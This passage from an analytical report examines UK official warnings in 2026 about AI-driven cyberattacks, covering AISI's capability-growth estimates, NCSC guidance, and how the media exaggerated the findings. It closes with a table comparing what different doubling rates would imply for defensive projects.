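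The review is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model that can carry out a longer chain of known steps has a longer time horizon even if it invents no new kinds of attack. But the review covers a period that ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the lack of new kinds of attack is weak evidence of what attackers could do with the best models.

Evidence from the autumn fits the same pattern. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes an NCSC alert about several intrusions since September that involved autonomous tools. The attackers mostly found exposed systems and tried lists of weak passwords, much faster than before, rather than exploiting new flaws or known ones that nobody had patched.

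The NCSC asked organisations to treat Cyber Essentials as a starting point and to spend more. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that "for decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The NCSC also concluded that finding and patching every flaw by hand can't keep up with AI, so developers eventually need to build technology that prevents whole classes of flaw. That is a much bigger request than any in the April letter, and it applies mostly to software companies. The government had committed more than £300 million to cyber and AI security in October, including £120 million for AISI.

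### The NCSC's post of December 2026

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to accompany AISI's results on Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

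Haigh combined AISI's test with the NCSC's knowledge of how real companies protect themselves. AISI can show that a model broke into one well-protected network, but not how many real networks are weaker. The NCSC sees many real networks, so its opinion on that question is useful, although Haigh did not estimate what share are weaker. The phrase "perhaps likely" is not on the scale that intelligence analysts use, where "likely" alone means about 55% to 75%, so it is best read as one expert's tentative view.

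Haigh also warned that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The weaker claim that some ordinary companies are vulnerable is better supported.

Haigh expects open-weight models as capable as GPT-6 Astra during 2027, citing AISI for a lag of 4 to 6 months. AISI's range in July was 4 to 7 months. Astra was released in September 2026, so that range would put comparable open-weight models between January and April 2027. Haigh's "during 2027" sensibly allows for a slower pace.

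Haigh asked organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That cut-off is lenient, because an analysis from March 2026 also predates Mythos Preview. At AISI's estimated rate, the best models' horizon would grow nearly fourfold between March and December 2026.

The advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, is much harder to follow, because a hurried update can break a system that a business depends on. Going by VulnCheck's median of 80 days from publication to exploitation, most updates aren't that urgent, but a company often can't tell in advance which ones are. Haigh recommended replacing or taking offline any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assuming until then that an attacker may already be inside.

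### How the finding changed in retelling

Others soon repeated the loose wording of the ministers' April letter. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* told members that "AISI's latest report" had found frontier model capabilities doubling every four months, although AISI had not yet published a report with that finding. Computer Weekly also wrote of "frontier model capabilities".

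Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* said that cyber capabilities specifically were "now doubling every four months". But AISI's estimate covered models released up to February, and AISI had no measured rate for the months since then when the article appeared.

Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, went further in comments to IT Security Guru (2026). He described the rate as twice the pace recorded just months earlier and concluded that businesses' time to prepare was running out faster. AISI fitted a curve to past test results and did not measure how long defenders have left.

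Headlines changed the Five Eyes statement even more. The agencies had warned that risk assumptions could go out of date within months. The headline of an AFP story on CBS News, *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, turned this into a prediction that security systems would fail. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) put AI-powered attacks in the future, although the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. The agencies were partly to blame, because their other sentence about months sounded like a countdown.

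The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure appeared with three different levels of confidence. The assessment called the attacks "highly likely". The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without a qualifier. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* called them "likely", a clearly lower probability on the analysts' scale.

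Most of these changes made progress sound faster or the danger closer. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, did the same on 30 November when he said frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. But in June the Five Eyes agencies, including Britain's, had predicted that the models would exceed the industry's expectations.

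### Whether to act on an uncertain trend

Patel called the April letter an "alarm bell" that business leaders would be wise to heed. Huntress sells security services, so it benefits when companies are worried, but officials without that commercial interest agree that companies should act now. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, wants every organisation to modernise its technology to keep pace with a rapidly changing world.

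Much of the case for calm comes from the same officials. Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* that in April Horne did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". Tom Lovell of the IT company Infinity Group similarly thinks AI is accelerating a problem that many organisations already had. VulnCheck's Garrity called AI's effect real but modest.

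But Horne also called for "10 times urgency" in the same interviews. An old flaw does as much damage as a new one if an attacker finds it first. By November, Horne saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents. So the view that AI has invented nothing new justifies concentrating on basic protections, but not delaying them.

OpenAI responded differently to the alarm over Zero Energy. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the company said AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards, with extra vetting for anyone who wants wider access. This is a fair point about what most criminals could do with the model in December, but it is much less reassuring about 2027 if Haigh is right about open-weight models.

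In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* that AI would reveal more weaknesses than organisations could deal with. The backlog of unfixed flaws in 2026, which is defenders' main difficulty, suggests Whitehouse was right. Whitehouse also expects the country to end up much more secure, after a "painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI in their defence.

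How much the exact doubling time matters depends on how long a defensive project takes. This table shows how much the best models' time horizon would grow during projects of different lengths if each rate continued:

| Length of project | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 8-fold |
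| 2 years | 8-fold | 34-fold | 64-fold |

A company that can introduce passkeys or clear its overdue updates in a month should do so whichever estimate is right. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment has a harder decision, because the three rates imply attackers of very different ability by then, and nobody knows whether any of the rates will last that long. Taking the old equipment off the internet in the meantime is safer than relying on defences that only work if models stay below a certain level, because it removes the easiest way in for weak and strong models alike.

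Exaggeration can make these decisions worse. A board told that AI will get past security systems within months may decide that ordinary upgrades are pointless, or buy an expensive AI product while the company's servers still use default passwords.
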